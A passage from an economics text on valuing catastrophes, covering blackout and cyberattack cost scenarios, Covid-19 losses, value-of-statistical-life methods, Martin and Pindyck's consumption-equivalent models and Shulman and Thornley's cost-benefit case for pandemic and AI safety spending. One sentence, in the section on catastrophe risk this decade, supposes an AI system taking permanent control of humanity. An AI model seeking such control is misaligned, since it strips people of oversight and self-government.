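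Chile had a nationwide blackout two months earlier. Gonzales, Ito and Reguant estimate from tax and card records that it cost $70 million on the day, but $36 million after four days of catch-up spending. Car sales fell by 60% and recovered almost completely. Supermarket sales fell by 25%, but most of that loss was permanent, presumably because people don't make up for missed meals. Allowing for catch-up lowered the estimated value of lost load from $2,170 per megawatt-hour to $1,118.

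People can put off buying a car for a day much more easily than they can put off all their shopping for a month. In a long outage, some companies would go bankrupt before customers returned, and the survivors might not have enough spare capacity to make up for lost production. The recovery rates from Spain and Chile are therefore a poor guide to Event B.

### A modelled attack on the power grid

No recorded blackout in a rich country has been both as wide and as long as Event B would require, so analysts also rely on hypothetical scenarios. The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies modelled one for the insurance market Lloyd's of London in *Business Blackout* (2015). In the scenario, hackers destroy or damage 50 generators in the northeastern United States, and 93 million people lose power across 15 states and Washington DC, an area that accounts for 32% of US output. The report also models a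 version in which the same number of generators suffer worse damage and power returns more slowly, and an extreme version with 100 damaged generators.

| Version | Time until 90% of power returns | Equivalent days with no power in the area | Direct loss | GDP loss over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 weeks | 3.8 | $61 billion | $243 billion |
| Slower recovery | 3 weeks | 8.1 | $130 billion | $544 billion |
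| Extreme | 4 weeks | 13.8 | $223 billion | $1,024 billion |

Electricity companies lose $1.15 billion of sales in the standard version, about a fiftieth of the direct loss, because electricity is cheap compared with the value of what people do with it.

To estimate the effect on GDP from the direct loss, the researchers assumed that exports from the affected area stop during the outage, and that consumption and labour productivity there fall by half. In the standard version, 29.5% of the US population is without power for the equivalent of 3.78 days in a quarter of about 91 days. National consumption for the quarter therefore falls by 0.295 × 0.5 × 3.78/91, or 0.61%. They entered these changes into a model of the whole economy, along with a 5% fall in confidence in the standard version and a 20% fall in the extreme one.

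The resulting GDP loss is four times the direct loss in the standard version and 4.6 times in the extreme one. Some of this extra loss comes from the assumed fall in confidence, which is largely guesswork because nobody has experienced such an event. The scenario describes deaths from heat, accidents and failed hospital generators, but the GDP figures don't include a value for them.

### Event B in days of lost power

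The same kind of arithmetic shows how severe a blackout would have to be to cause Event B. The immediate loss, as a share of the year's GDP, is

share of the economy affected × fall in output there × days / 365

A failure that halved output across the whole country would have to last 36.5 days to cost 5% of annual GDP. If it halved output only in the area that Lloyd's considered, it would have to last 114 days, about eight times as long as the equivalent outage in the extreme version.

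Event B's loss of $1.55 trillion is therefore plausible only for a failure that people cannot repair within a few weeks. If $1.55 trillion were only the immediate loss, catching up at the Chilean rate would reduce it to about $800 billion, while the fourfold increase in the Lloyd's model would raise it to $6.2 trillion. With a 0.1% yearly chance, two analysts who agreed about the blackout itself could therefore estimate expected losses as far apart as about $0.8 billion and $6.2 billion a year.

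### A modelled attack on payments

Lloyd's and the Cambridge centre later modelled a cyberattack on a major payment system, described in Lloyd's *Counting the economic cost*. They estimated an average loss to the world economy of $3.5 trillion over five years. The mildest of three versions costs $2.3 trillion and has a 1-in-30 chance of happening in a year, while the most severe costs $16 trillion and has a 1-in-1,000 chance. In the model, the economy recovers fully by the third year. The United States loses $1.1 trillion, more than any other country.

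Lloyd's puts the expected global loss at $140 billion, or 4% of $3.5 trillion, which implies a yearly chance of an attack of about 4%. At that probability, the expected US loss is about $44 billion a year, compared with $1.55 billion for Event B. The attack does less damage than Event B, and its expected loss is 28 times as high only because its assumed probability is 40 times as high.

That probability seems high given what Lloyd's reports about the industry. Most payment companies run their own software and have few systems in common, so an attack would have to be extremely sophisticated to disable many of them. Lloyd's also sells insurance against such attacks. Its scenario is therefore more useful for estimating the damage than for judging how likely the attack is.

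Accidents involving AI might be smaller and more frequent than either scenario. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, summarises a 2025 report he wrote with David Frelinger for the research organisation RAND. They used past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters as models for damaging AI incidents, with costs from millions of dollars to billions or more. Jackson considers all of them well below a national catastrophe, but warns that enough of them could cancel out much of the benefit of AI. A thousand incidents a year, costing $1 billion each, would each year do about two-thirds as much damage as Event B.

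### Deaths and ill health in the Covid-19 pandemic

Lost GDP can be a reasonable first measure of the harm from a payment failure, but it misses much of the harm from a disaster that makes people ill or kills them. In *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus*, David Cutler and Lawrence Summers (2020) estimated the pandemic's total cost to the United States, assuming the country would largely contain the virus by the autumn of 2021.

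| Loss | Cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Output | $7.6 trillion | 47% |
| Early deaths | $4.4 trillion | 27% |
| Long-term physical illness | $2.6 trillion | 16% |
| Anxiety and depression | $1.6 trillion | 10% |

Lost GDP made up less than half of Cutler and Summers's total. For deaths, they multiplied a forecast of 625,000 by a VSL of $7 million, which they considered cautious. Their *Appendix to "The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus"* explains the other figures. They expected 3.2 million people to survive severe illness, a third of them with lasting damage, and valued that damage at 35% of a VSL per person. They also estimated that 79 million more adults had mental health symptoms than before the pandemic, and valued a year of symptoms at $20,000 per person.

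The $7.6 trillion estimate of lost output is the sum of the yearly gaps, through 2030, between official GDP forecasts made before the pandemic and those made in July 2020. The gap was about $1.5 trillion in 2020, close to the loss in Event B, and narrowed to $0.25 trillion in 2030. About a fifth of the total came in 2020, so most of the estimate depended on how slowly the economy would recover.

The economy recovered faster than forecast, while confirmed deaths eventually passed 1.2 million. At $7 million each, those deaths alone come to $8.4 trillion, so GDP losses probably left out well over half of the harm. Measures that kept deaths down also caused part of the lost output.

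### Destroyed assets and lost growth

GDP measures what a country produces in a year, not what it owns. When a generator burns out, the country is poorer, but GDP falls only by the value of the electricity and other goods that people can't produce without it. Building a replacement then raises GDP, even though it only restores what the country had before. In the standard version of Lloyd's grid-attack scenario, insurers pay $633 million for damaged generators. Replacing them would add to GDP and might make the recovery look better than it was.

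Analysts who correct for this by adding property damage can count some losses twice. A factory's value comes from what it will produce, so its full value already includes some of the output lost while it is out of use. The Perryman Group's *Preliminary Estimates of Economic Costs of the February 2021 Texas Winter Storm* (2021) starts from property damage, adds the effects on other businesses, and arrives at $86 billion to $129 billion of lost output over the long term. This is 20 to 30 times the estimate by Golding and colleagues, but the two estimates measure different things. Perryman's covers the whole storm, while Golding's covers only the missing electricity. A government deciding whether to protect power plants needs an estimate of the damage that protection would prevent.

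A one-year comparison also misses slower growth. If Event B led companies to cancel investments and output stayed 1% lower forever, the country would lose about $310 billion every year. Even if the economy never grew, the present value of those losses would be $15.5 trillion at a 2% discount rate and $4.4 trillion at 7%. At the lower rate, a permanent 1% loss is ten times as large as a 5% loss for one year. Both Lloyd's scenarios assume a full recovery within about three years, so they exclude this possibility.

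### Lost earnings as the value of a life

The lost-output approach can also value deaths by counting what the victims would have earned, which economists call the human-capital method. Suppose the million victims of Event A are a cross-section of Americans with an average of forty years left to live. US output is about $86,000 per head, and workers receive roughly 60% of it in pay, so each victim's lost earnings average about $51,600 a year. This average includes children and retired people, who earn little or nothing.

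| Discount rate | Lost earnings per victim | Event A |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.06 million | $2.1 trillion |
| 2% | $1.41 million | $1.4 trillion |
| 3% | $1.19 million | $1.2 trillion |
| 7% | $0.69 million | $0.7 trillion |

Valued with the VSL, the harm from Event A was $14.2 trillion, about seven times the undiscounted figure and twelve times the figure at 3%. If earnings grow by 1.1% a year, as HHS expects, discounting at 3% gives nearly the same figure as the 2% row.

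The gap is so large because pay measures what a person produces for others, while the VSL measures what she would give up to stay alive. She also values her health, her plans and time with her children, which her pay doesn't measure.

Lost earnings would undervalue the life of even someone who cared only about what she could buy. The method counts every dollar of her future spending equally, but the dollars that buy food and shelter matter much more to her than the last few she spends on a better phone. This is why the woman with utility *u*(*w*) = 6 − 1/*w* had a VSL of five times her lifetime wealth, although her utility depended only on wealth.

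### Counting the same loss twice

An analyst who adds a victim's lost earnings to the value of a statistical life (VSL) counts most of those earnings twice, because the VSL already covers what the victim would have spent on herself. If a worker earns $60,000 a year, spends $48,000 on herself and pays $12,000 in tax that benefits other people, the analyst can reasonably add only the $12,000.

For Event A, adding all the lost earnings at a 3% discount rate would raise the total from $14.2 trillion to $15.4 trillion, an error of at most 8%. The error could be much larger in a poor country. The lower of the two VSLs that Pega and colleagues calculated for low-income countries is only about 27 times a year's income. Forty years of lost earnings, calculated as for Event A, come to about 14 times a year's income, so adding them would raise the total by about half. A careless estimate for Event C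 could therefore exaggerate the harm most where the VSL is lowest.

Cutler and Summers added the VSL of the victims to the whole fall in GDP without removing the overlap, which is the output the victims themselves would have produced. The error is small, because most of the output disappeared when living people stopped working, travelling and shopping. Even if each of the 625,000 victims would have produced $86,000 a year for ten years, their output would come to about $540 billion, or 7% of the lost GDP. The real overlap must be much smaller, since nearly 80% of the deaths in their data were among people 65 or older.

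The overlap grows when an analyst compares GDP over a longer period. The victims of Event A would have produced about $86 billion in the first year, but about $2 trillion over forty years at a 3% discount rate.

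## Models that count deaths and lost output together

Some economists put deaths and lost output on one scale by asking how much consumption people would give up to avoid them. The consumption equivalent of a disaster is the percentage cut in everyone's consumption that would be as bad as the disaster. It cannot exceed 100%, however many people die, whereas the VSL multiplied by the number of deaths can exceed a country's total wealth.

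### Covid-19 deaths and one year's consumption

Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020), in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, asked how much of one year's consumption Americans would give up to avoid the pandemic's deaths. They divided EPA's VSL of $7.4 million in 2006 dollars by the forty years a forty-year-old has left, which gives $185,000 a year, or about six times what the average American consumed in 2006. They estimated that the average victim would lose 14.5 years of life. If the virus killed 0.44% of the population, the loss would be 0.0044 × 14.5 × 6, or 38% of a year's consumption. At the 0.81% death rate implied by an early Imperial College London study, it would be 70%.

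Hall and colleagues considered these figures too high, because the multiplication treats every dollar given up as equally painful. They assumed instead, as Weitzman did, that the value of an extra dollar is proportional to *C*<sup>−*η*</sup>, where *η* measures risk aversion. If *L* is the result of the simple multiplication, the consumption equivalent is

1 − [1 + (*η* − 1)*L*]<sup>−1/(*η* − 1)</sup>

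With *η* at 2, this simplifies to *L*/(1 + *L*), so 38% falls to 28%, and 70% falls to 41%. These are shares of consumption, which is smaller than GDP. Americans consumed about $14.7 trillion a year just before the pandemic, so 28% was about $4.1 trillion. A death rate of 0.44% would have killed about 1.45 million Americans, not far above the 1.2 million deaths later confirmed.

Much of the reduction from 38% to 28% comes from assuming that the country pays the whole cost in one year. Hall and colleagues point out that a country could also cut investment, which would spread the loss of consumption over time. If Americans spread it evenly over ten years, ignoring growth and interest, they would give up 3.7% of consumption a year, or 37% of one year's consumption in total. The simple multiplication is therefore a reasonable guide only if a country can pay gradually.

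### Permanent losses

Because death is permanent, Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, compare mass death with a permanent cut in consumption. Estimates of the VSL range from about 3 to 10 times a person's lifetime consumption. Martin and Pindyck use 7 and set the utility of being dead to match. With *η* at 2, a death is as bad as a living person permanently losing 87.5% of her consumption.

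If a disaster kills a share *φ* of the population, *L* is 7*φ*, and the permanent cut comes from the same formula that gave 28% for Covid-19. The table shows the results for disasters of different sizes. The calculation for Event C uses the assumption that the VSL is the same multiple of consumption in every country.

| Disaster | Share killed | Simple product, *L* | Equivalent cut, *η* = 2 | Equivalent cut, *η* = 4 |
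|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event A | 0.3% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| Similar to the 1918–19 flu | 5% | 35% | 26% | 21% |
| Twice as deadly | 10% | 70% | 41% | 31% |
| Event C | 56% | 389% | 80% | 57% |

For Event A, the simple product is almost exactly right. For Event C, it implies that people would give up nearly four times what they consume, which is impossible. The VSL is also less reliable for risks this large.

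Every death counts equally in this calculation, so it includes no catastrophe-aversion premium. The equivalent cut in consumption grows more slowly than the number of deaths only because each further cut is harder to bear. A higher *η* strengthens this effect, so a smaller cut does the same harm.

### Pandemics and recessions that recur

Martin and Pindyck's full model includes pandemics, which kill part of the population but don't change what survivors consume, and economic contractions, which kill nobody but permanently lower everyone's consumption. Both strike at random and can happen repeatedly. Most catastrophes of either kind are fairly small, and a few are very large.

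The model's low-risk version has a 2% chance of a pandemic each year, with an average death rate of 4%, roughly that of the 1918–19 flu. A contraction comes about every 13 years and cuts consumption by 12% on average. In the high-risk version, pandemics are twice as frequent, and contractions come every 3.4 years and cut consumption by 5% on average.

Willingness to pay here means the share of consumption that people would give up every year, forever, to remove a threat. It follows from the same formula once *L* includes future deaths:

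*L* = *sm* / (*ρ* + *m* − *r*)

Here *s* is the VSL as a multiple of lifetime consumption, and *m* is the share of the population that pandemics are expected to kill each year. In the low-risk version, *m* is 2% of 4%, or 0.08%. *ρ* is the discount rate on future consumption, which is 8% when *η* is 3, and *r* is an adjustment for the risk of contractions, about 3%. With *s* at 7, *L* is 0.56% divided by 5.06%, or 11%, and willingness to pay is 9.5% of consumption.

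Martin and Pindyck round this to 10%, and they get 18% in the high-risk version. Part of the 10% comes from the risk of contractions. If contractions never happened, *r* would be zero, and people in the low-risk version would give up only 6.3% of consumption to remove the threat of pandemics. Contractions make future people poorer, so any further loss matters more to them. Economists call a threat that has this effect a background risk. Pandemics are likewise a background risk for contractions. People would give up about 23% of consumption to avoid contractions alone, and by the model's formulas, removing both threats is worth about 29%, less than the sum of the two separate figures.

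The next table applies the formula to other values of *η* and the VSL.

| Risk aversion, *η* | Low risk, VSL 3 × lifetime consumption | Low risk, VSL 7 × | Low risk, VSL 10 × | High risk, VSL 7 × |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.8% | 10.4% | 14.3% | 19.9% |
| 3 | 4.4% | 9.5% | 12.8% | 17.8% |
| 4 | 4.8% | 10.0% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

The result depends far more on the VSL than on risk aversion (*η*). Cutting the VSL from 7 to 3 times lifetime consumption roughly halves the result. Raising *η* has two effects that largely cancel out. Contractions do more harm when people are more averse to risk, which raises willingness to pay. But a higher *η* also reduces the weight on losses in a richer future, which lowers willingness to pay.

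Two of the model's assumptions bias the result in opposite directions. It treats contractions as permanent, although Emi Nakamura and colleagues found that countries on average regain about half of the lost output. The model therefore overstates the background risk. It also understates the harm of pandemics by assuming that they do no economic damage to survivors, which Covid-19 showed to be wrong.

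Neither assumption is likely to change the comparison with actual spending. Even with a VSL of only two or three times lifetime consumption, Martin and Pindyck find that avoiding pandemics was worth $0.5 trillion to $1.3 trillion a year to the United States in 2018. The budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main federal public health agency, was then about $8 billion. But willingness to pay is only an upper limit on sensible spending, so a government still needs to know what prevention costs and whether it works.

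### Event A as a consumption equivalent

To express Event A in these terms, suppose that its million victims are a cross-section of 330 million Americans, that survivors consume as much as before, and that consumption is about $21 trillion a year, or two-thirds of GDP. The one-year figure uses the US Department of Transportation's VSL of $14.2 million and an *η* of 2. The others use a VSL of 7 times lifetime consumption, and the two payments also use an *η* of 3.

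| Measure | Share of consumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| One-year cut as bad as Event A | 40% | $8.5 trillion, once |
| Permanent cut as bad as Event A | 2.1% | $440 billion a year |
| Permanent payment to remove a 0.1% yearly chance of Event A | 0.027% | $5.6 billion a year |
| The same payment with the risk of contractions | 0.043% | $8.9 billion a year |

The one-year cut is worth much less than the $14.2 trillion that the VSL gives for a million deaths, because people would have to give up so much at once. The cut falls further, to 35%, if *η* is 3.

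The yearly payments are also below the $14.2 billion a year calculated from the VSL, mainly because of discounting. Large losses can't explain the difference, since the payments are tiny. Martin and Pindyck take lifetime consumption to be forty times yearly consumption, so a VSL of 7 lifetimes equals 280 years of consumption. But their model discounts future consumption at 8%, which makes a lifetime worth only about 12.5 years of consumption today, so each death counts as about 88 years. Transportation's VSL is about 220 years of consumption per head. If that figure is right, the model's payments for Event A are too low, and so are its results for pandemics.

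### Why catastrophes can't be assessed one at a time

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis considers each project separately. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that this can give the wrong answer when projects are large enough to change a whole society's consumption. Preventing any one of several catastrophes on its own can be worth the cost even when preventing all of them is not.

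In their simplest example, two catastrophes, a war and a plague, are certain to happen at a future date unless prevented. Each would halve consumption at that date, and preventing each costs 35% of consumption both today and at that date. Utility is −1/*C*, which corresponds to an *η* of 2, and the example ignores discounting.

| Catastrophes prevented | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total utility |
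|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Either one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

People would give up 40% of consumption to prevent the war alone, or the plague alone, and each project costs 35%, so each passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But they would give up only 60% to prevent both. After giving up 40% for the first, they would pay at most another 20% of their original consumption for the second, which is a third of what they have left. That is less than the 35% it costs, so they do best to prevent one catastrophe and accept the other. Paying for the first project makes the society poorer, so a second sacrifice is more painful. The first project also makes the future less bleak, so the second does less good.

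Background risk, by contrast, raises the value of preventing a disaster. Preventing the war would be worth 33% if the plague were impossible, but the threat of the plague raises this to 40%.

With more than two catastrophes, even starting with the most valuable project can be a mistake. Martin and Pindyck give an example with three unnamed catastrophes, again with *η* at 2. Suppose one is an AI disaster, and preventing it is worth half of consumption and costs a third. The others are a pandemic and a nuclear war, and preventing each is worth 37.5% of consumption and costs 20%. These numbers are illustrative.

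Comparing the options requires converting each benefit *w* into *B* = (1 − *w*)<sup>1−*η*</sup> − 1 and each cost *τ* into *K* = (1 − *τ*)<sup>1−*η*</sup> − 1. Benefits add across projects and costs multiply, so the score for a set of projects comes from dividing 1 plus the sum of the *B*s by the product of the (1 + *K*)s. Doing nothing scores 1, and the best set has the highest score.

| Catastrophes prevented | Score |
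|---|---|
| AI disaster | 1.33 |
| Pandemic or nuclear war, but not both | 1.28 |
| AI disaster and one of the others | 1.39 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| Pandemic and nuclear war | 1.41 |

If a government faces a pandemic, a nuclear war and an AI disaster and can prevent only one, it should prevent the AI disaster. If it can prevent more than one, it should prevent only the other two. Starting with the most valuable project would therefore lead that government to spend a third of its consumption on preventing the AI disaster, which it should have left out.

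Small projects can cause the same problem if there are enough of them. Suppose a society faces many identical threats, and preventing each is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%. It should prevent only 17 of them if *η* is 2, and only 6 if *η* is 4.

Martin and Pindyck also apply their rule to rough estimates for seven real threats, each of which would cost 1% to 4% of consumption to prevent. Preventing any one of them alone is worth more than it costs. With *η* at 2, the best policy prevents a major virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. With *η* at 4, it prevents the climate catastrophe, the virus, nuclear terrorism and floods. The virus and nuclear terrorism are on both lists, which is some reason to give them priority, but many of the estimates are little more than guesses.

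For threats that kill people, this calculation replaces deaths with a percentage cut in consumption at least five times the percentage of people killed. The later model counts deaths directly but has no such simple scoring rule, so a government would have to compare every combination of projects.

### AI risk beside pandemics and nuclear war

AI was not among the seven threats, but the same reasoning applies to it. Suppose a government had already carried out the best policy for those seven, and analysts then estimated the benefit of a small AI safety measure as though all seven threats were still present. Under the scoring rule, that estimated benefit would have to be about 1.45 times the measure's cost with *η* at 2, and nearly five times with *η* at 4. Analysts who estimated the benefit with the other programmes in place could use the ordinary test.

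No government has come close to removing those threats, so this is not a strong reason to reject AI safety measures today. It matters most for proposals that would cost several per cent of consumption. For a measure that costs 0.01 per cent, analysts mainly need to describe the other dangers correctly. If an AI disaster would leave survivors, the remaining threats of pandemic, war and recession increase the value of preventing it.

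Most AI safety measures would reduce the chance of a disaster without eliminating it. Martin and Pindyck's model can easily be used to value such measures, because halving the chance of a catastrophe gives exactly half the *B* of eliminating it. Measured as a share of consumption, halving the chance is worth slightly more than half as much as eliminating it. With *η* at 2, preventing their major virus is worth 15.9% of consumption, and halving its chance is worth 8.6%.

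AI risk also overlaps with other threats. A pandemic caused by a virus that someone engineered using AI is also an AI disaster, so an analyst who assessed the two risks separately could count the same deaths twice. Martin and Pindyck deal with a similar overlap between nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism by treating them as one threat when a single policy would prevent both. If a safeguard stops people from using AI to design viruses, an analyst could likewise count the pandemics it prevents as benefits of that safeguard and leave them out of the benefits of other programmes.

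Nuclear war is harder to include because the method needs a cost of prevention. A column published by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, discusses nuclear war only briefly, partly because it is far less clear how anyone could prevent it. A high willingness to pay to avoid nuclear war does not help in choosing between projects if nobody can say what the spending would achieve.

In both of Martin and Pindyck's models, someone always survives a catastrophe and may suffer the next one. Extinction reverses the effect of background risk. If an AI disaster and a nuclear war would each kill everyone, the danger of nuclear war makes preventing the AI disaster less valuable, because humanity might die out anyway. Suppose each has an independent 10% chance of happening this century. Removing the AI risk raises the chance of survival from 81% to 90%, a gain of 9 percentage points. If the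 chance of nuclear extinction were 50%, the gain would be only 5 points.

The VSL plays a smaller part in some models of extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives death the same utility as living at bare subsistence, so the value of survival depends on how far above subsistence people live and how much they value the difference. Martin and Pindyck instead base the cost of a death on the VSL, so the two models' results are not directly comparable, even though both are shares of consumption.

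## The cost-benefit case based on people alive today

A government can also value protection against a catastrophe using the VSL alone, without modeling the whole economy. Richard Posner made rough estimates this way in 2004 for dangers such as asteroids. Shulman and Thornley later used official US cost-benefit methods to argue that the government should spend far more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters, even if it gives no weight to future generations.

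### From asteroids to future generations

Posner's book *Catastrophe* focuses on asteroid strikes, a particle-accelerator accident, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism. He set aside attacks by superintelligent machines, which he thought would need decades of scientific progress to become a real threat. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, describes how Posner's "inverse cost-benefit analysis" divides what governments spend each year on avoiding a disaster by the loss it would cause. The result is the yearly probability at which the spending would equal the expected loss. Posner concluded that governments should spend more if the disaster is much more likely than that.

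Posner supposed that an asteroid two kilometres wide would kill 1.5 billion people and valued each life at $2 million, for a loss of $3 quadrillion. Governments were spending about $4 million a year on the asteroid threat, which would match the expected annual loss only if such an asteroid struck about once in 750 million years. The estimated frequency is about once in 250,000 years, or 3,000 times as often.

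Posner's treatment of extinction was much odder. For a ten-kilometre asteroid that would kill everyone, he cut the value of a life to $50,000 because the yearly probability was below one in a million. He counted six billion deaths and doubled the total to allow for people who would never be born, which gave $600 trillion. That makes killing everyone only a fifth as bad as killing 1.5 billion people. Parson finds none of Posner's reasons for the cut persuasive. The VSL is a price per unit of risk, so it already allows for people paying less to remove a smaller risk. Posner also did not keep to the low figure. His other estimate for extinction, $336 quadrillion, is 560 times the first. In a talk reported by the magazine Reason, he put the cost of a plague that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, counting $7 million per life and $300 trillion for suffering.

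Parson also objects that Posner compared total spending with the total expected loss, rather than the next dollar spent with the harm it prevents. Suppose that spending *E* lowers the probability of a loss *L* according to *P* = *kE*<sup>−*a*</sup>, where *a* measures how well the spending works. The best level of spending is then *a* times the expected loss, *P* × *L*. If *a* is 0.1, a government should spend a tenth of the expected loss, but Posner would wrongly tell a government already spending that amount to spend more.

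Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, also used asteroids as his example, but he counted the value of all the future lives that extinction would prevent and saw no need to discount them. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) takes the same approach, with a baseline discount rate of zero and a horizon on the scale of a million years.

Counting future lives this way can justify spending almost any amount to reduce extinction risk. Suppose a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives, and an analyst values each life at $7 million without discounting. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would then be worth $7 trillion, more than a fifth of US GDP. Even a reduction of one in a billion would be worth $7 billion. Shulman and Thornley wanted an argument that did not depend on numbers like these.

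### The calculation for Event C

Shulman and Thornley, an adviser to the charitable funder Open Philanthropy and an Oxford philosopher when they wrote the chapter, addressed it to longtermists. These are people who are particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well. The chapter proposes a package of measures for the US government to fund over ten years. The costs are rough:

| Measure | Cost over ten years |
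|---|---|
| Pandemic defences in President Biden's 2023 budget, such as prototype vaccines and better protective equipment | $176.4 billion |
| A Nucleic Acid Observatory, which would search rivers and wastewater for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| More money for the body that implements the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Steps to lower the risk of nuclear war | Up to $10 billion |
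| AI safety research and governance | Up to $10 billion |
| Total | $319.6 billion |

Rounding up generously, they estimate that the package would cost less than $400 billion. They assume that it would lower the probability of Event C over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since Event C would kill at least five in nine people, each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that would prevent an expected 181,500 deaths.

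At $7 million per death, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range in 2021, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and that the benefit comes only at the end of the decade. At a 7% discount rate, they divide the benefit by 1.07<sup>10</sup>, or 1.97, which leaves $646 billion, enough for the package to pass the cost-benefit test.

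By one estimate, about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to people who were alive in 2025. Excluding future generations leaves a benefit of $517 billion, which is still more than the cost.

Shulman and Thornley consider these assumptions too cautious and think the package would probably lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points. The table shows how the results change as their preferred figures replace the cautious ones.

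| Assumptions | Benefit | Benefit divided by $400 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1pp cut, $7 million VSL, 7% discount rate, only Americans alive today | $517 billion | 1.3 |
| The same, all Americans | $646 billion | 1.6 |
| 0.5pp cut, $7 million VSL, 7% | $3.3 trillion | 8 |
| 0.5pp cut, $11.8 million VSL, 7% | $5.5 trillion | 14 |
| 0.5pp cut, $11.8 million VSL, 3% | $8.05 trillion | 20 |

The larger cut in risk multiplies the benefit by five, while the higher VSL multiplies it by 1.7 and the lower discount rate by 1.5. Most of the increase therefore comes from the cut in risk, which is the number with the least evidence behind it.

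The timing assumption is cautious. If the costs and the reduction in risk were both spread evenly over the decade, discounting would affect them equally, and the ratio in the low case would be about 3.2 at any discount rate.

Shulman and Thornley also try valuing life-years instead of deaths. At $100,000 per quality-adjusted life-year, the benefit is $412 billion, barely above the cost. American researchers often cite a threshold of $50,000, which would halve the benefit and make the package as a whole fail the cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley reply that nobody has updated that figure for inflation or growth since the mid-1990s, and they believe many of the individual measures would still pass.

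### How little the AI spending has to achieve

Biosecurity takes up about 94% of the itemised budget and AI about 3%. The fact that the package as a whole passes a cost-benefit test is therefore mostly evidence about biosecurity measures, such as vaccines and wastewater monitoring, rather than about AI spending.

Shulman and Thornley do not calculate a separate result for AI, but their figures allow one. In their low case, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, so the $10 billion of AI spending breaks even if it cuts the risk by 0.1 × 10/646, or about 0.0015 points. That is a 1-in-65,000 chance of preventing Event C during the decade. If only Americans alive today count, the chance has to be about 1 in 52,000.

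The required risk reduction is small only because the budget is small, and this doesn't show that the spending would achieve it. If each dollar in the package lowered the risk equally, the AI work would account for 0.003 points of the 0.1-point cut and be worth about twice its cost. It might do better than that because so little of this work is being done now. Shulman and Thornley put worldwide spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year, and $10 billion over a decade would be at least ten times as much.

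The $10 billion covers research and work on rules and institutions, but not what people would lose if those rules delayed useful AI systems. A law that slowed AI development would therefore have to reduce the risk by much more than 1 in 65,000 to justify its cost.

### The risk of a catastrophe this decade

Shulman and Thornley estimate that an American has about a 1% chance of dying in a catastrophe over the next decade. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord puts the existential risk at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, and he has separately put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5%. Together these give a 17% chance of at least one of the three (1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 1.85% a decade if the risk is spread evenly over the century. Shulman and Thornley multiply this by 5/9 to get 1.03%, then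 allow for people who would die of something else first, which brings it to about 1%.

Some of these figures do not measure the chance of Event C. An AI system that took permanent control but left people alive would cause an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense without killing 5 billion people, and the VSL would not measure the loss. If only half of Ord's AI catastrophes killed that many people, the total would fall from 1.85% to about 1.3% a decade. The nuclear figure relies on smoke from burning cities ruining harvests worldwide, which some scientists doubt. Shulman himself thinks this kind of nuclear winter is less likely than the cited estimate suggests, though he still expects deaths in the billions. An engineered pandemic, by contrast, could kill 5 billion people without ending humanity's prospects, so Ord's 3% is too low for this purpose.

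Forecasts from 2025 give a similar order of magnitude. The forecasting community Metaculus gave a 33% chance that the world's population would fall by at least 10% within five years at some point before 2100, which is about 5% a decade. Even if such a disaster never killed more than 10% of people, each person's chance of dying in one would be about 0.5% a decade, half of Shulman and Thornley's figure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* uses almost the same threshold in its questions to experts, superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) and the public. Analysts cannot use these forecasts directly in the calculation for Event C, because the threshold of 10% of humanity is about 800 million people.

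The benefits depend only on the reduction in risk, so the 1% figure does not enter the calculation. It matters because it makes the reduction believable. To break even in the low case, the whole package has to lower the risk by 0.062 percentage points. That is about 3% of a 1.85% risk but 62% of a 0.1% risk, and it would be impossible if the risk were 0.05%.

For AI alone, forecasters disagree much more. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports forecasts from 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. In a larger tournament in 2022, the median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The next table uses each forecast as the chance of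 Event C from AI, spread evenly over the forecast's period. The last column gives the share of that risk that the $10 billion would have to remove to break even.

| Forecast | Risk per decade | Share of the risk to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group, 20% by 2100 | 2.9% | 0.05% |
| Ord, 10% over a century | 1.05% | 0.15% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 3% by 2100 | 0.39% | 0.4% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 0.38% by 2100 | 0.05% | 3% |
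| Sceptical group, 0.12% by 2100 | 0.016% | 10% |

Someone who agrees with the concerned group could support the spending even if she expected it to reduce the danger very little. A sceptic would need to believe that it could remove a tenth of the danger, which is demanding but not absurd for a programme that would multiply current spending.

Past accuracy does not show whether to believe the experts or the superforecasters. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares their 2022 forecasts with the outcomes of 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and finds that the two groups did about equally well.

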